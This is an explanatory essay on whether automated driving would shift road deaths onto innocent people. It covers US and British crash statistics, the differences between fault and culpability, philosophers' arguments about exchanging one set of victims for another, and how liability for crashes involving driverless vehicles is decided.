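# Transfer of Deaths in Automated Driving: Who Bears the Risk When Crashes Fall on Innocent Road Users

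## Who dies on the roads now, and through whose fault

In automated driving, a vehicle's computer does all the driving, including watching the traffic, for at least part of a journey. Supporters expect it to reduce road deaths because a computer does not drink, fall asleep or look at a phone. Some writers object that there could still be a transfer of deaths, in which some group of people dies in greater numbers or at a higher rate even though fewer people die overall. They argue that many of the people killed today are drivers who were drunk, speeding or otherwise at fault, while the victims of automated vehicles would more often be people who did nothing wrong.

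The objection starts from a claim about who dies now that is only partly right. In the United States, fewer than one in five people killed on the roads is a drunk driver. For most of the others, readers cannot tell from the official statistics whether the person who died bore any responsibility.

### The toll in the United States and Great Britain

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, records every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths that year, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, a rate of 1.10. NHTSA's press release of November 10, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports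 Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02. That rate is best compared with the 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because the second half of the year is usually deadlier. The detailed breakdowns below are for 2024.

British roads are far less deadly than American ones. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* records 1,602 deaths in 2024, or 0.47 per 100 million vehicle miles, about two fifths of the American rate. For 2025, the transport research organisation TRL (2026) reports a final count of 1,538 deaths. Traffic that year came to 342.6 billion vehicle miles, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* (2026), so the rate was about 0.45. The human baseline, meaning the crash or death rate of human drivers with which people compare an automated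 system, therefore depends a great deal on which drivers and roads one picks.

### Victims inside and outside vehicles

Of the Americans killed on the roads in 2024, 7,080 were pedestrians (18 percent), 1,103 were cyclists (3 percent) and 6,228 were motorcyclists (16 percent). Including a few hundred others, such as people in wheelchairs, vulnerable road users (those with no vehicle body to protect them) made up 38 percent of the dead, up from 20 percent in 1996. They account for about half of road deaths in cities and 22 percent in the countryside.

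Pedestrian deaths seem to have dropped again in 2025. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents the state road safety offices, projects 6,732 (GHSA, 2026), while the 8 percent fall in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) implies about 6,500. Cyclist deaths rose 4 percent while deaths in nearly every other group fell, so the distribution of deaths among road users can change without automation.

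A group can also make up a larger share of road deaths while facing less danger. In Great Britain, pedestrians were about a quarter of those killed in 2024 (409 people, according to official figures in Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety*), against 18 percent in the United States. Yet 1.2 pedestrians died per billion miles of traffic in Britain, compared with 2.1 in America. British pedestrians were a larger share of a much smaller total. Anyone who finds that bystanders make up a larger share of deaths under a new system therefore has to check whether more bystanders are dying, or only fewer people inside cars.

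In 2024, 21,224 people died in single-vehicle crashes, 54 percent of all road deaths. This figure includes pedestrians hit by a car, because a crash counts as single-vehicle when only one motor vehicle is involved. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) puts 6,349 of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in this category. Of the remaining 14,875 people, at most 1,473 were cyclists or others outside a vehicle, so between 34 and 38 percent of all road deaths were of people in or on the only vehicle in the crash. They include passengers and drivers who swerved to miss a deer, as well as drivers who were racing, so this is not the share of people who died through their own fault.

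### Deaths in crashes with a drunk driver

NHTSA counts a driver as drunk at a blood alcohol concentration of .08 grams per decilitre or higher, the legal limit in every state except Utah, where it is lower. In 2024, 11,904 people died in crashes involving at least one such driver, 30 percent of all road deaths. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) sorts these deaths by the role of the person killed, and an older NHTSA fact sheet does the same for 2011.

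| Who died | 2011 | 2024 | Share of all road deaths in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk drivers | 6,507 (66%) | 7,247 (61%) | 18% |
| Passengers riding with them | 1,612 (16%) | 1,483 (12%) | 4% |
| Occupants of other vehicles | 1,049 (11%) | 1,858 (16%) | 5% |
| People outside vehicles | 710 (7%) | 1,316 (11%) | 3% |
| Total | 9,878 | 11,904 | 30% |

So the usual victim of drunk driving is the drunk driver, and this is the solid part of the objection to automation. A technology that did nothing except keep drunk people from driving would save more of them than of anybody else. It would also save a good many others. In 2024 there were 4,657 victims of these crashes who were not drunk drivers, and 3,174 of those were third parties, people who had not been riding with the drunk driver at all. Deaths among third parties rose by 80 percent between 2011 and 2024, while deaths among the drunk drivers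 rose by 11 percent. (A small part of the increase may come from a change of definition: since 2022 NHTSA has counted riders of motorized bicycles as cyclists, where it used to count them as motorcyclists.)

Of the 11,904 deaths, 68 percent occurred in crashes where at least one driver had an alcohol concentration of .15 or more, nearly twice the limit. NHTSA points out that the label means a drunk driver was involved, not that drink caused the crash. If a sober driver hits a drunk one who is waiting at a red light, and the drunk driver dies, that death is counted in the table's first row. NHTSA also estimates the alcohol level statistically wherever a test result is missing.

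Drink-driving explains only part of the gap between the two countries. Road Safety GB's *Drink-drive deaths fall in 2024* gives a central estimate of 220 deaths in British drink-drive collisions that year, within a range of 190 to 250. That is about 14 percent of British road deaths, against 30 percent in America. The legal limit in England and Wales, given in Transport Scotland's *Drink-drive collisions and casualties* as 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, is the same as the American .08. Excluding drink-drive deaths in both countries, the American death rate per mile would still be about twice the British one.

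### Causing a crash, being at fault and being culpable

Suppose a sober, attentive driver comes to a junction where an overgrown hedge hides the stop sign, drives through and kills a motorcyclist. She caused the crash, in the sense that it would not have happened if she had stopped. She may well also be at fault, because she broke a rule. A person is at fault when police, an insurer or a court judge that they broke a rule or a duty of care and that this led to the crash. (Each decides this in its own way, and they can disagree.) But she is hardly culpable, because she had no way of seeing the sign, and a culpable person is morally responsible for creating a danger through avoidable recklessness or carelessness. If she had seen the sign and driven on while typing a message, she would have been culpable as well.

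Now suppose that the motorcyclist was drunk but was riding slowly in his own lane, and that a sober rider would have died too. He was culpable for riding drunk, but his drunkenness did not cause the crash, so there is no reason to hold him at fault for it. NHTSA would still count him among the 7,247 drunk drivers, because it classes motorcyclists as drivers.

The objection to automation is about culpability, but people often cite "driver error", which is a looser category. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, discusses a well-known NHTSA estimate that driver error contributes to 94 percent of crashes. Some readers conclude that automation could prevent about that many. Goodall replies that human drivers would still hit automated vehicles, so a reduction that large would require an end to human driving. The estimate also doesn't measure culpability,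 because a driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming car has made an error but may have been as careful as anyone could ask.

### Why no official table counts culpable victims

NHTSA compiles its figures from police crash reports and similar records. Police can note where each person was sitting and give an opinion on speed, and a laboratory can measure alcohol. To establish culpability, someone would have to find out what a driver knew, whether the driver could have acted otherwise, and whether that would have made any difference. Criminal courts examine these questions for some surviving drivers, but they do not try the dead, so they do not establish which victims were culpable.

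In 2024, 11,288 people, 29 percent of all traffic deaths, died in speeding-related crashes. NHTSA counts a crash as speeding-related if police charged any driver in it with a speeding offence, or if an officer indicated that racing, breaking the limit or driving too fast for the conditions was a factor. The person who died may therefore be the speeder or the speeder's victim, and NHTSA's overview does not separate the two. Adding these deaths to the drunk-driving deaths would also count some people twice, because many crashes fall under both headings.

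Other kinds of carelessness are harder to detect after a crash. NHTSA attributes 3,208 deaths to crashes involving a distracted driver and 644 to those involving a drowsy one, but Goodall warns that crash records capture both conditions with low confidence and do not capture emotional driving at all. The true numbers could be much higher. About a third of the 41,912 car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, including survivors, were drunk, speeding or both. The rest are a mix of blameless drivers whom someone else hit and careless drivers whose carelessness nobody recorded, in unknown proportions.

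Seat belts further complicate the question of fault. Among car and light-truck occupants who died and whose belt use is known, 48 percent were not wearing one. A sober woman without a belt who dies when a drunk driver hits her car has contributed to her own death but not to the crash. It would be odd to call her culpable in the sense that matters here, since she mainly endangered herself.

The tables support some rough inferences about fault. The drunk drivers who died, 18 percent of all victims, were nearly all culpable for driving drunk, and most of them probably helped to cause the crash that killed them. The third parties who died in the same crashes, another 8 percent, were probably mostly innocent. But 70 percent of road deaths happen in crashes without a drunk driver, and the tables offer no good way to separate the culpable from the innocent in those crashes. The single-vehicle figures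 help only a little. About 32 percent of drivers in fatal single-vehicle crashes were drunk, or roughly 39 percent if crashes that killed pedestrians are excluded. Most drivers in the typical "own fault" crash were therefore under the limit, and there is no record of what, if anything, they did wrong.

### Innocent passengers and culpable pedestrians

A person can be innocent inside the reckless driver's car or culpable outside it. Many of the 1,483 passengers who died while riding with drunk drivers had no say in the driving. Of the 221 children aged 14 and under who died in drunk-driving crashes in 2024, 117 were riding with the drunk driver, more than were in other vehicles and on the street combined. An adult who knowingly accepts a lift from a drunk friend takes a foolish risk, but the friend creates the danger. A passenger who urges the driver to race is more culpable.

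Pedestrians, for their part, are drunk more often than the drivers who hit them. In an estimated 27 percent of the crashes that killed a pedestrian in 2024, the pedestrian was at or over .08; in 15 percent a driver was. A drunk pedestrian met a driver with no alcohol in the blood in 1,465 crashes, while a pedestrian with no alcohol met a drunk driver in 685. In 57 percent of cases neither had drunk anything. The estimate for drivers is probably the shakier of the two, because about a quarter of these pedestrians died in hit-and-run crashes, and a driver who flees is hard to test. (Fleeing is a serious wrong, but it comes after the crash and does not prove that the driver caused it.)

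*US pedestrian deaths fall second straight year*, from the state officials' association GHSA, holds that drunk walkers put themselves at risk but that drivers "bear the brunt of responsibility" because they operate machines heavy enough to kill. That seems right as a general view. Walking home drunk is often the responsible alternative to driving. But this general view does not settle individual cases. A person who runs across a dark motorway for a dare has endangered the people in the cars too.

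### Driverless vehicles and supervised driver assistance

How far automation could change any of this depends on whether it replaces the human driver or only helps one. Supervised driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible. A driverless vehicle has no one inside who is responsible for driving or supervising. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, distinguishes the two by responsibility, which stays with the driver when the system only assists. A "Level 4" system, the engineers' term for one that needs no human to step in within its intended area and conditions, performs the entire driving task and handles its own failures.

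Driver assistance and driverless systems therefore call for different tests. Scanlon and colleagues explain that researchers have asked how much safer assistance makes human drivers. People expect a driverless system, like a good driver, to start fewer crashes and to avoid some of those that others start. The choice of human baseline matters here because an average over all drivers includes drunk ones.

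The difference between driver assistance and a driverless car also changes who counts as culpable. A drunk man who drives home with driver assistance switched on is still a drunk driver, and if he dies in a crash he caused, he is a culpable victim, just as he would be in an ordinary car. If he instead takes a driverless taxi and it crashes and kills him, he is an innocent victim. Some of the shift towards innocent victims would therefore happen because people who used to drive had become passengers, even if no more bystanders died than before.

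## The argument that automation exchanges one set of victims for another

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, made an early form of the objection in "The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think", published in *Wired* in July 2013. Roughly 32,000 people a year were then dying on American roads, and Lin supposes that automated vehicles cut that number by half. The 16,000 lives saved are a net figure, which might come from saving 20,000 people while causing 4,000 new deaths. In that case, 12,000 of the 16,000 people still dying each year would have died without automation too, and the other 4,000 would have lived.

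Some of the 4,000 would die because of faults specific to computers, such as software bugs and misaligned sensors. Others would die because traffic moved differently. If a car leaves a junction two seconds later than it would have with a human driver, it meets different people further along the road.

Lin finds this troubling, and offers a harder case to bring out why. Suppose automation saves all 32,000 of the people who would have died, but 31,000 others die instead. The country is 1,000 lives better off, yet Lin doubts that people would be quick to accept the exchange. One could require that the people saved outnumber the new victims by at least two to one, which would allow the exchange of 20,000 for 4,000 and rule out the exchange of 32,000 for 31,000. Lin objects that nobody has a principle for choosing two rather than three or four. (Real audiences may worry less. Lin reports that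 the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to audiences and found them largely unconcerned, as long as the saved outnumbered the dead.)

Lin compares the exchange to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit posed in 1984. If a country uses up a natural resource, people living a century later are poorer. But a different policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those particular people would never have existed. It is therefore hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off, though most people still think the policy was wrong. The new victims of automated driving have a clearer complaint, since they already exist and each would have lived if human driving had continued.

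Lin himself replies that if chance decides who dies on the roads now, there was never any reason why those people in particular should be the victims, so there is nothing wrong with other unlucky people taking their place. He also thinks this need not violate the new victims' rights, because no one has a right never to be in an accident. This last claim needs more argument, because even if a pedestrian on a crossing has no right to be safe from every accident, she may well have a right that companies keep cars that run red lights off the road.

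### The version about reckless drivers

Lin's defence depends on most present victims being "arbitrarily and unpredictably doomed", which is false for some of them. A man who drives home drunk every Friday puts himself at much higher risk than his neighbours. The sharper version of the objection begins with people like him. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen comes close to it in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), where he grants that automation would almost certainly save lives but adds that it "would not necessarily save the right lives".

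If "innocent" means "not culpable", the argument goes like this:

1. Many of the people who die on the roads now are culpable drivers.
2. Driverless vehicles would put an end to deaths of this kind, because a person who is not driving cannot drive recklessly.
3. Driverless vehicles would still kill some people, nearly all of them innocent.
4. So more innocent people would die than die now, even if total deaths fell.
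5. It is wrong to bring in a technology that increases the number of innocent deaths, even if it saves a larger number of culpable people.
6. So a fall in total deaths is not enough to justify replacing human drivers.

The opening premise is true if "many" means something like the 18 percent of American victims who are drunk drivers, plus an unknown number of sober but careless drivers. The premise is doubtful if "many" means most. The premises about driverless vehicles do not apply to supervised driver assistance, which leaves the reckless driver at the wheel. Someone who holds that a death is equally bad whoever dies can also reject the moral premise.

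There is also a gap in the logic. Even if nearly everyone who still dies is innocent, it does not follow that more innocent people die than before, because that depends on how many people still die. The gap is easy to miss because four different claims sound alike:

- Different people die.
- Innocent people make up a larger share of the dead.
- More innocent people die.
- Some group of road users faces a higher risk.

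### Different people die

Almost any change to traffic exchanges one set of victims for another. In *Could Driverless Cars Harm People That Human Drivers Would Not?*, an article for the American National Standards Institute, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins gives the example of campaigns against drunk driving. People who would have driven drunk take a taxi or get a lift from a friend instead, and occasionally one of those trips presumably causes a death that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody concludes that the campaigns were wrong. Jenkins also treats the net number of deaths and injuries prevented as the right measure of such policies, but the example shows only that creating new victims does not by itself make a policy wrong. There may still be other objections.

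Even Lin's harder case is less strange than it looks. A new national speed limit would soon change where cars were at almost every moment. Because fatal crashes depend on coincidences of a second or less, most of those in later years would be different from the ones that would have happened under the old limit. If the new limit brought deaths down from 32,000 to 31,000, perhaps only a few of the 31,000 would be people who would have died under the old one. Most people would still regard the new limit as an ordinary, modest success. If Lin's case seems much worse, that may be because readers imagine someone choosing 31,000 particular people to die.

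The trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, also makes automation look like an exchange of victims. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) likens supporters of driverless taxis who count net lives saved to people who pull the lever and congratulate themselves. But nobody can name Lin's 4,000 new victims in advance, whereas the bystander can see the person on the side track. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) relies on this difference in its reply to Lin, arguing that the exchange would be a problem only if it raised the risk to an identifiable group.

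### Innocent people make up a larger share of the dead

Automation raises the innocent share of deaths almost by definition, because a passenger cannot be at fault for the driving. If every vehicle were driverless, the only culpable victims would be people such as reckless pedestrians, drunk cyclists and passengers who tamper with the controls. The innocent share would be close to 100 percent however safe the vehicles were.

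Suppose that 60 of every 100 people killed in crashes today are innocent, and that driverless vehicles cut deaths from 100 to 1. If the one person killed is a passenger, the innocent share of deaths rises from 60 percent to 100 percent, while the number of innocent deaths falls from 60 to 1.

Practically all of the people who die in airline crashes are innocent, because passengers do not fly the plane. Yet in the American figures that Goodall compiled for 2008 to 2017, about 0.001 people on board died per 100 million person-miles of airline travel, compared with 0.28 for cars. It would be odd to prefer cars because more of their victims were at fault.

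### How far deaths must fall before fewer innocent people die

The claim that more innocent people die is harder to establish, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Let D be the number of deaths a year now, c the share of those deaths that are of culpable people, and r the fraction by which automation reduces total deaths. Innocent deaths now number (1 − c)D, and total deaths after automation number (1 − r)D. Suppose, as the objection does, that everyone who still dies is innocent. The change in innocent deaths is then:

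(1 − r)D − (1 − c)D = (c − r)D

So innocent deaths rise when r is less than c and fall when r is greater than c. If 40 percent of today's victims are culpable and automation cuts deaths by 30 percent, innocent deaths rise from 60 to 70 for every 100 people who die now. If automation cuts deaths by half, innocent deaths fall to 50.

Some pedestrians and cyclists would still be reckless after automation, so assuming that everyone killed is innocent makes automation look slightly worse than it would be. If a share k of the remaining victims is culpable, innocent deaths after automation number (1 − k)(1 − r)D, and the break-even point drops from c to (c − k)/(1 − k). With c at 40 percent and k at 10 percent, automation would have to cut total deaths by more than a third, rather than by more than 40 percent, for innocent deaths to fall.

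The formula describes a complete changeover, and it gives wrong answers when applied to national totals while most people still drive. Suppose that driverless vehicles take over a tenth of all driving and halve the deaths that result from it, and that 40 percent of victims are culpable everywhere. Of every 100 deaths, that tenth used to account for ten, six of them innocent. With driverless vehicles, it accounts for five, all innocent. The national total has fallen by only 5 percent, far below c, but there is one fewer innocent death because the other nine tenths of driving still produces 54. (For simplicity, this leaves out crashes between driverless and human-driven vehicles.) The formula works during a partial changeover only if both r and c are taken from the driving that has switched.

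Nobody knows the true value of c, because no official table counts culpable victims. If drunk drivers are the only victims counted as culpable, the American figures for 2024 put c at 18 percent. If a driverless fleet prevented every death in a drunk-driving crash and left the number of other deaths unchanged, total deaths would fall by 30 percent, well above c. Innocent deaths would rise only if the fleet increased those other deaths by more than about 17 percent. Innocent deaths fall in this example because reckless drivers kill other people as well as themselves. The 30 percent is somewhat too high, since drink did not cause all of those crashes.

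Counting speeding and distracted drivers as culpable would raise c, perhaps by a lot. It would also raise the number of deaths that careful automated driving could be expected to prevent, though not necessarily by as much. A driver who speeds on an empty road and hits a tree adds to c without endangering anyone else. If many of today's culpable victims died that way, innocent deaths could rise under a system that changed total deaths only modestly.

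Much therefore depends on how large an improvement people demand. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, discuss the idea, popularised by a 2017 Kalra and Groves report, that automated vehicles should go into use once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. Drunk drivers alone account for more than 10 percent of deaths, so the objection has some force against such a low standard. At the other end, Goodall describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, which suggested that people would tolerate automated vehicles that were 75 to 80 percent safer. Such a large reduction in deaths would also reduce innocent deaths, unless at least three quarters of today's victims were culpable, which is hard to believe.

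Some driverless taxis may already do better than that. Waymo's June 2026 analysis, cited by the trade group NetChoice, found 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than with human drivers in the same five areas. If deaths fell by a similar proportion, innocent deaths would fall steeply for any credible value of c. But most people seriously hurt in a crash survive, so the figure mainly reflects injuries. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company yet has enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

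### Two systems that save equally many lives

Even where innocent deaths do rise, we cannot tell from the number whether anyone is in more danger than before. The following example uses invented round numbers and, for simplicity, counts all pedestrians and cyclists as innocent.

| Who dies | Now | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable drivers | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Other vehicle occupants | 35 | 50 | 35 |
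| Pedestrians and cyclists | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| All deaths | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Innocent deaths | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Systems A and B both cut total deaths by 30 percent and raise innocent deaths from 60 to 70, so they are equally good or bad by those two measures. They differ in their effect on pedestrians and cyclists, fewer of whom die under system A than now, while 40 percent more die under system B.

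Fewer people also die inside vehicles under System A, 50 instead of 75. Deaths of innocent occupants rise from 35 to 50, because everyone in a vehicle is now a passenger and so counts as innocent. Some of the 50 are former reckless drivers, whose deaths now add to the innocent total without harm to any careful person.

Careful riders as a group have gained if more than 15 of the 50 dead are former reckless drivers, because fewer than 35 are then people who would have been innocent anyway. If fewer than 15 are former reckless drivers, careful riders have lost.

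Under system B, the people outside the vehicles are clearly worse off. All ten extra deaths are among them, and relabeling can't explain these deaths because the victims were innocent both before and after the change. Careful occupants are safer than before, since the 35 occupants who die include some former reckless drivers. If the objection to automation is that it protects other people by endangering bystanders, that objection applies to system B but not to system A.

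### Some group of road users faces a higher risk

In a similar example with larger numbers, Goodall writes that an automated vehicle might be unacceptable if it killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives on balance. Goodall's reason is that benefits to one class of road user should not come at the expense of another. The example does not depend on culpability, because the 100 pedestrians would have the same complaint even if the 1,000 occupants were all sober, careful drivers and their children.

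The concern about groups and the concern about individual victims became mixed up early. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, credits Lin with arguing that a fall in total deaths may be unethical because making one group safer may make another less safe, and illustrates this with a rise in cyclist deaths. Lin's article in *Wired* is instead about a change in which particular people die. That could happen even if the number of cyclist deaths and every cyclist's risk stayed the same.

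Innocent deaths can fall overall even when the risk to one group rises. Koopman imagines that every car in America becomes driverless overnight and annual deaths drop from about 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. If 40 percent of today's victims are culpable, innocent deaths have fallen from about 24,000 to 10,000. But schoolchildren are in far greater danger than before, and Koopman expects the public would reject the technology.

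People might object to Koopman's example for three reasons: the victims are children, their risk has gone up, and the cars are breaking the law. Koopman and Widen offer a case that isolates the lawbreaking, in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent but automated vehicles rolling through stop signs cause every remaining death. Many people would still be angry about the bad driving, but no deaths would have been transferred onto pedestrians, who as a group would be far safer than before.

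Koopman's third example is the closest to system B. Well-off people ride in driverless taxis and face no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. From a baseline of 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, that would mean about 22,600. If nobody else died, the total would still be more than 40% below the present one. The example is extreme, but it adds a consideration beyond the number of deaths. People who both walk and ride may find a greater danger on foot worth accepting in return for safety in the car, but people who never ride would face the greater danger without that benefit.

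Testing this argument requires deciding what counts as a group. Koopman and Widen refer to a "distinguishable group of road users", and their examples include children, cyclists, road workers and people with darker skin. People belong to these groups before any crash happens. "People who die because of a software fault" is not a useful group, because its members can be identified only after they die, and its numbers would rise under any automated system with a single fatal bug. "Passengers" is also a poor choice, because if all vehicles became driverless, every former driver would be a passenger, and passenger deaths could rise even though each person who rode in a car was safer than before. Very small groups are unsuitable too, because with enough of them, deaths in at least one will rise by chance in almost any year.

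How dangerous a vehicle appears also depends on how the risk is measured. In Goodall's figures, buses killed 1.6 people outside the bus for every 100 million miles they drove, twice the 0.8 for cars. For every 100 million hours of driving, however, buses killed 17.8 and cars killed 20.9. Buses look worse by the mile because they are slow and run mostly in crowded streets. They also carry more people than cars do, so a city whose residents moved from cars to buses would have fewer vehicles on its streets and might well have fewer pedestrian deaths.

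A pedestrian's chance of being killed by a vehicle in a given year depends on the danger per mile driven and the number of miles driven. Koopman warns that cheap automated travel is likely to increase miles driven, and could increase total deaths even if the vehicles were moderately safer than human drivers. If automated vehicles were 20 percent less dangerous to pedestrians per mile, but people travelled 50 percent more miles in them, the danger to pedestrians would rise by 20 percent.

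## How fault for a crash is decided, and who pays

After a serious crash, a police officer usually gives the first official view of who was at fault. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes a simple case. A human driver ran into the back of a driverless taxi that, according to Waymo, was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the human for following too closely. Such a finding settles only whether somebody broke a traffic rule, not who pays.

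### From the police report to the courtroom

Next, a claims adjuster at each insurer reviews the police report, the photographs and the drivers' statements, and the insurers agree on how to split the blame, such as 80 percent to one driver and 20 percent to the other. They want to settle the claim for an amount both will accept, so the split is partly a guess at what a jury would decide. Most claims end there, without a court examining what happened.

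An injured person who sues normally has to prove that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused her injury. Koopman and Widen define negligence as falling short of the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. The burden of proof can decide a case. In November 2026, according to Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*, a Florida appeal court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose passenger was hurt when the bike tipped over. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer negligence unless the rider disproved it.

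Under a rule called negligence per se, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse automatically counts as negligent, so the injured person does not have to show what a prudent driver would have done. The injured person must still show that the offence led to the crash. A claim against the drunk motorcyclist in the earlier example would therefore fail, because a sober rider would have crashed too. The driver who missed a stop sign behind a hedge might not automatically count as negligent, because the hedge could be an excuse.

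Often both sides made a mistake, and American states then follow one of three rules. Under pure comparative fault, the victim's payment shrinks in proportion to her share of the blame. Under modified comparative fault it shrinks in the same way, but she gets nothing once her share reaches 50 percent (in some states, once it passes 50). Under contributory negligence, which survives in a handful of states, any fault at all on her side bars the claim. For a pedestrian with losses of $100,000, the results look like this:

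| Pedestrian's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Modified comparative fault | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

A woman who steps off the kerb a moment early might therefore collect $90,000 in one state and nothing in another. These percentages of fault are a poor guide to culpability. A nine-year-old killed while chasing a ball into the road may be assigned a share of the fault, but hardly anyone would blame him for his death the way they would blame a drunk driver for causing one.

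### When the driver is a computer

All of this assumes that a person was driving. Koopman and Widen imagine a licensed driver who switches on an automated system, reclines her seat as the manufacturer invites her to, and falls asleep. An hour later the computer runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing, and police arrest the sleeper. If she had been driving, she would almost certainly have been negligent, and prosecutors might have charged her with homicide. But she was asleep with the manufacturer's approval, and a computer can't be prosecuted or made to pay. Koopman and Widen think American law hasn't settled who is responsible for such a crash. They propose that courts hold the computer to the standard of a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible.

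The usual alternative is product liability, under which the family must show that the vehicle was defective. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests that Florida courts use. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

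The choice between negligence and product liability matters most to people with ordinary injuries. In a negligence claim, showing that the car ran a red light is nearly enough to establish fault. In a design claim, the victim's lawyers may have to hire engineers to examine the software and propose a better version, which costs far more than the compensation for a broken wrist. A German government ethics commission recommended product liability in 2017. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability but also allow negligence claims, because these are cheaper and quicker for everyday crashes.

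Under either kind of claim, a good overall safety record is no defence for a particular crash. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If courts applied the same principle to computers, a manufacturer whose vehicles halved road deaths would still owe full damages to the family of a pedestrian its software negligently killed. Legislators could change this by shielding manufacturers from such claims. Unless they do, courts will deal with a transfer of deaths one victim at a time, and the people saved will not be parties to any of the cases.

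An automated car's computer can also record what its sensors detected and when it braked, which ought to make fault easier to establish than it is when two drivers remember a crash differently. But the manufacturer usually holds the records. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Florida lawsuit described below, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. The judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

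One way to keep the old system is to require a human to watch the road and step in, and to blame that person when a crash happens. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this as long as people can do it and it prevents crashes, but they doubt that people will still be able to do it as the technology improves. Cars in Germany had about one injury crash per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If automated vehicles did better, the person in the driving seat would have to stay alert, with nothing to do, for an emergency that came perhaps once in two million kilometres. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a state that blames people for failing at an impossible task lies about them and so defames them. They argue only about blame and leave open whether such a person might have to contribute money.

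### Why at-fault crashes alone are a misleading count

Companies that run driverless vehicles often stress that they are seldom to blame for the crashes their vehicles are in. Koopman and Widen show how this could be true even of a fleet that had made the roads more dangerous. They imagine driverless taxis that are hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are, with the driver behind blamed every time. The taxis are probably hit more often because they brake when the drivers behind don't expect it, sometimes for an obstacle that isn't there, which engineers call phantom braking.

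A driverless taxi fleet can be at fault in fewer crashes than human drivers and still be in more crashes overall. In an invented example, human-driven cars on certain streets are in 20 crashes per 10 million miles, and their drivers are at fault in ten. Over the same distance on those streets, the driverless fleet is at fault in four crashes and gets hit in 24 others. Its at-fault rate is 60 percent lower than the human rate, but its total crash rate is 40 percent higher. The additional crashes hurt the taxis' passengers and the people behind them, who may be driving just as they always did. A motorcyclist behind a taxi could die in a crash that police record as his fault.

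Koopman and Widen's other case comes from a real robotaxi crash in California. At night, an automated vehicle is about to turn across oncoming traffic on a multi-lane road. A speeding car is approaching in a turn-only lane. The computer predicts that this car will slow down and turn, as the lane marking requires, so it starts the automated vehicle's turn first. The other car goes straight instead. The computer detects that its plan has failed and makes an emergency stop in the other car's path, and the crash injures several people. The company says the crash should not count against its safety record because the speeding driver was more at fault.

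The speeding driver broke the rules, but Koopman and Widen think a crash was likely even at a legal speed with similar timing, because the computer had relied entirely on the other driver making a turn that the driver had given no sign of making. It could have waited a few seconds for a gap, and there would probably have been plenty late at night. Stopping in front of fast traffic was also a poor response. A rule that ignores every crash for which someone else is more than half to blame would leave these mistakes out of the record. Koopman similarly objects that if a crash is 49 percent the computer's fault and 51 percent the human's, a company might count the computer as having no fault at all.

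Koopman and Widen therefore ask that an automated system have a lower rate of at-fault crashes than human drivers and a lower rate of crashes in total. They would let a company describe a crash as not its fault only when its share of the blame was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent. A fleet's at-fault crashes also have to be compared with human drivers' at-fault crashes, not with all the crashes human drivers are in. A typical two-car crash involves one driver at fault and one who is not, so counting all crashes would about double the human figure and make the fleet look safer by comparison than it is.

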